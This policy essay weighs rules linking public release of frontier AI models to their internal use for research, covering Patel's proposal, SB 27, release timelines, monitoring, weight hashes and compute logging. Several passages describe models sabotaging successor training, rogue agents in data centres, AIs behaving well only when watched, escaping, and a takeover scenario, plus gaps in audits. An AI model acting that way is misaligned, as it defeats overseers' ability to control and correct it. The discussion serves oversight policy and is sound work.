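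SB 27, a California bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December, takes a middle position. For a set period after a model's weights last changed, the largest developers could sell access to the model but not use it to automate frontier AI research, as *Analyzing SB 27* explains (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Developers could therefore earn money from the model during that period, but the bill would not require them to release it.

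### One model under each rule

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March 2027 and tests it for a day before giving it to staff. The company needs three months to prepare a public release, roughly as long as the public waited for a Mythos-class model in 2026.

| Rule | Public can use the model from | Company can use it to build a successor from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 June | 2 March |
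| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 1 June | 15 March |
| Amodei's wait, set at 90 days | 1 June | 30 May |
| Brinton's rule | 1 June | 1 June |
| Patel's rule | 1 June | 30 August |
| Patel's rule, with an earlier release | 1 April | 30 June |

In the first three rows, the company chooses to release the model in June and could cancel the release without losing any research time. Under Brinton's and Patel's rules, the company could not use the model for research until after releasing it. The last row shows how Patel's rule would change a company's incentives. If the company finished its release work two months sooner, it could also start using the model for research two months sooner.

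As an example, Patel says Anthropic should not have used Mythos for AI research unless Fable was also available to the public. Fable came out in early June 2026, so with the 90 days added, research use would have begun in early September at the earliest, more than six months after staff actually got Mythos.

### What public use would reveal

Patel expects public trials to help developers improve a model's alignment and to alert voters and governments to what AI can do. Customers try models on problems that no test suite includes, and they have no reason to keep quiet about the results. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report supports this part of the argument, because it relied partly on outsiders' experience with Opus 4.6.

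*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project, offers the guess that limiting access to a few selected partners, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing, misses most of the benefits of full release. Full release shows more people what a model can do and lets outside researchers use it for safety work.

But the company could release a weakened version to the public and keep the original for its researchers. Patel would permit some weakening, since the public version should have classifiers and monitors to stop it from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Patel also thinks it might be sensible for that version to refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to speed up their own work during the wait.

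That refusal would hide the ability that matters most for judging a company's pace. The public would learn a lot about the model's mathematics and everyday coding, but little about how well it designs training runs. For that, outsiders would still need an evaluator with access to the unrestricted model.

A company could also release the full model but ration its computing power. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. The fund also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude, leaving the rest for customers.

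Suppose a model succeeds at a hard research task once in 200 independent attempts. A customer who can afford ten attempts has about a 5% chance of seeing it succeed, while a company that makes a thousand attempts with the same model has a chance above 99%. A release rule would therefore reveal more if the company also had to sell outside researchers enough computing power to repeat its experiments.

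### Whether a model unsafe for the public is unsafe for research

Patel's central claim is that a company that does not trust a model with the public should not trust it to build its successor. Patel compares doing so to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and then leaving it at home with the baby. A model that builds its successor could poison the training data or leave weaknesses in the software meant to contain the next model, which would be even more capable.

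An obvious objection is that a company can vet its staff, while the public includes people who want to do harm. If one user in ten million wanted to make a biological weapon, a model with a hundred million users would have about ten such users. A research staff of a few thousand would very probably include none. A company might therefore have a good reason to withhold even a perfectly obedient model from the public, because the model would also obey people who want to do harm.

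Patel answers that monitors too weak to catch a model helping with a bioweapon cannot be trusted to catch a group of rogue agents in the data centre. This is persuasive when the company is worried about what the model will do on its own, but much less so when it is worried about what customers will do with the model. A monitor that looks for dangerous biology can have a list of known warning signs, while sabotage of a training run may look like ordinary programming, so a company could be bad at one kind of monitoring and fairly good at the other.

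Vetting also protects less than it seems to. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that often "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, and the agents caused the trouble.

In AdamYedidia's restatement of Patel's argument, a company should take the smaller risk with a model before the larger one. The essay changed AdamYedidia's mind about releasing very powerful models, but AdamYedidia doubts that a trouble-free release is much evidence that a model is safe for research. The doubt is reasonable because customers don't put a model in charge of training its successor, so a model that would misbehave only in that role could go through 90 days of public use without incident.

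### Rivals and the pressure to release

Release also helps competitors, who can use the model in their own research or train their models on its answers (distillation). *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing a model, though it guesses that the benefits are greater. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, note that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to distil. A rule that hurries American models into public use could have the opposite effect. The best Chinese open-weight models are only about three months behind, so 90 days is a long time for a rival to be able to use a model that its own developer cannot use for research.

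Patel's answer to this is to have models refuse AI research requests, and Anthropic has begun trying to block such use. Refusals should make direct use harder, but they would do less to prevent distillation, because a rival can learn a lot from a model's answers to ordinary programming questions, which the model has to answer to be useful to customers.

Patel's rule could also put a company at a disadvantage to its American competitors, because it bars a company only from using a model to build "its successor" too early. Read literally, it would let OpenAI use a new Claude model in its research on the day of release, while Anthropic had to wait until the ninetieth day. Lawmakers could avoid this by barring every large developer from using any model for frontier research until the model had been public for long enough.

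Tying research to release would also add to the commercial pressure to release quickly. A company already loses sales when it delays a release, and under Patel's rule it would lose research time as well. In the example above, two extra months of safety work would mean two fewer months of research with the new model. Patel says that companies should take the time to make a model honest and build its safeguards, and that they need not release every model they train. But because the rule rewards haste, it would need a separate safety standard that a model must meet before its 90 days could begin.

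### The case against delaying release alone

Governments and companies often respond to a dangerous model by holding back its release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, from June 2026, argues that this can make matters worse unless the company also holds back development and internal use. In the post's hypothetical takeover scenario, a company uses one AI internally to build a stronger one, which is able to take over once it reaches the public. A safety test just before public release comes too late, because the internal AI has already shaped the stronger one's goals.

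By then the test may not stop anything. An AI capable of taking over might behave well only while people are watching, or outmanoeuvre those who want to delay it. It might escape, or a thief might steal its weights. A company racing a competitor would also find it very hard not to use such a useful system. The post therefore recommends intervening earlier, when the company first lets an AI automate its research. In a footnote, it favours public release before internal research use for any model nearly or fully able to automate AI research. This is close to the rule Patel proposed five months later.

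The post accepts that the answer depends on how dangerous the models are. Delaying the first models that could help cause a catastrophe probably reduces misuse in the short term. The effect over one to five years is less clear, because public use also helps defenders understand the threat, and a sudden jump in public capability could catch society unprepared. The post rates the catastrophic risk from Mythos-level models as quite low and tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training. Its author is "far from confident" about the wider conclusion.

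Existing law slightly encourages companies to keep models internal, the outcome the post warns about. SB 53 requires a transparency report only on release, so releasing a model takes slightly more work than keeping it for staff. Patel's rule would give a company a reason to release the model anyway.

### The case for keeping frontier models internal

Some insiders want the reverse of Patel's rule. Mills reports that one solution under discussion is to keep the most capable models inside the leading companies, which could sell products for science, mathematics and business without giving customers general access to the models. Customers would get results such as a drug candidate or a proof, but nobody outside the companies could ask the model for help making a weapon.

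Keeping the strongest models internal has advantages against misuse. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that the best protection in the near term might be a large gap between internal and public models, with defenders using models far better than anything an attacker can buy. It adds that this strategy would be very costly and would take discipline to carry out. The strategy would also leave a few companies with abilities that nobody else had, and outsiders would have to judge those abilities from the companies' public products.

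The proposal is weakest if the companies keep using the models to build better ones. A more consistent version would delay research use as well. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) calls this a "uniform" lag because it applies to both internal and external use. It would address both misuse and self-improvement, but the public would learn nothing from the model during the wait.

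Patel's rule could be stricter than it sounds. Mills's sources said researchers had no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models, and some thought there might never be one. If a company could never make a model safe enough to release, it could never use that model to build another. The rule would then come close to the halt in development that some of those insiders want and Amodei considers infeasible and undesirable. A government that adopted the rule would have to be willing to accept that result, or companies would soon ask for exemptions.

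### What regulators would have to check

A regulator would first have to establish that the public and internal models are the same. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a method for a related rule. The company sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights, and the waiting period starts that day. Changing even one weight changes the hash. Comparing hashes works well if the public version's safeguards are separate programs that check inputs and outputs. If the company has trained the public version itself to refuse certain requests, the hashes will differ, and the regulator will have to compare how the two models perform on private tests.

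The regulator must also decide when an update counts as a new model. annawang would start a new wait once a model is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. Gains from successive updates would count together, so a company could not avoid the rule by making many small ones. The company would initially judge whether a new wait was needed, and would pay a penalty if it judged wrongly. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

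Regulators would also need to set minimum standards for public access. Otherwise a company could release a model in name only, by charging a very high price, admitting a few hundred customers, or slowing the service until nobody used it for serious work. Lawmakers would have to decide whether an interruption, such as Fable's withdrawal in June 2026, pauses the 90 days, and whether staff must stop using the model too.

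Checking what staff do with the model is the hardest part. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) designed a system for measuring how much computing power a company spends on making AI more capable, and they think it could also verify waiting periods. The company would log every job on its chips, including the user, the model, the chip time and any research jobs the model started. It would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. They believe that with extra measures the error could be as low as about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat.

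For a company with the equivalent of a million H100 chips, 6% is 60,000 chips. It would be easy to detect thousands of agents working on a new training run from the logs, but much harder to detect a researcher who asks the new model for one good idea and tests it with the old model. Dean and Larsen also admit that it is hard to define research that improves capabilities. A tool for finding faults in a training run can make the next model both safer and stronger, and staff could honestly describe it as safety work.

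Logs and hashes cover only the models that a company declares, so the rule would still depend on embedded evaluators and on employees willing to report a hidden model.
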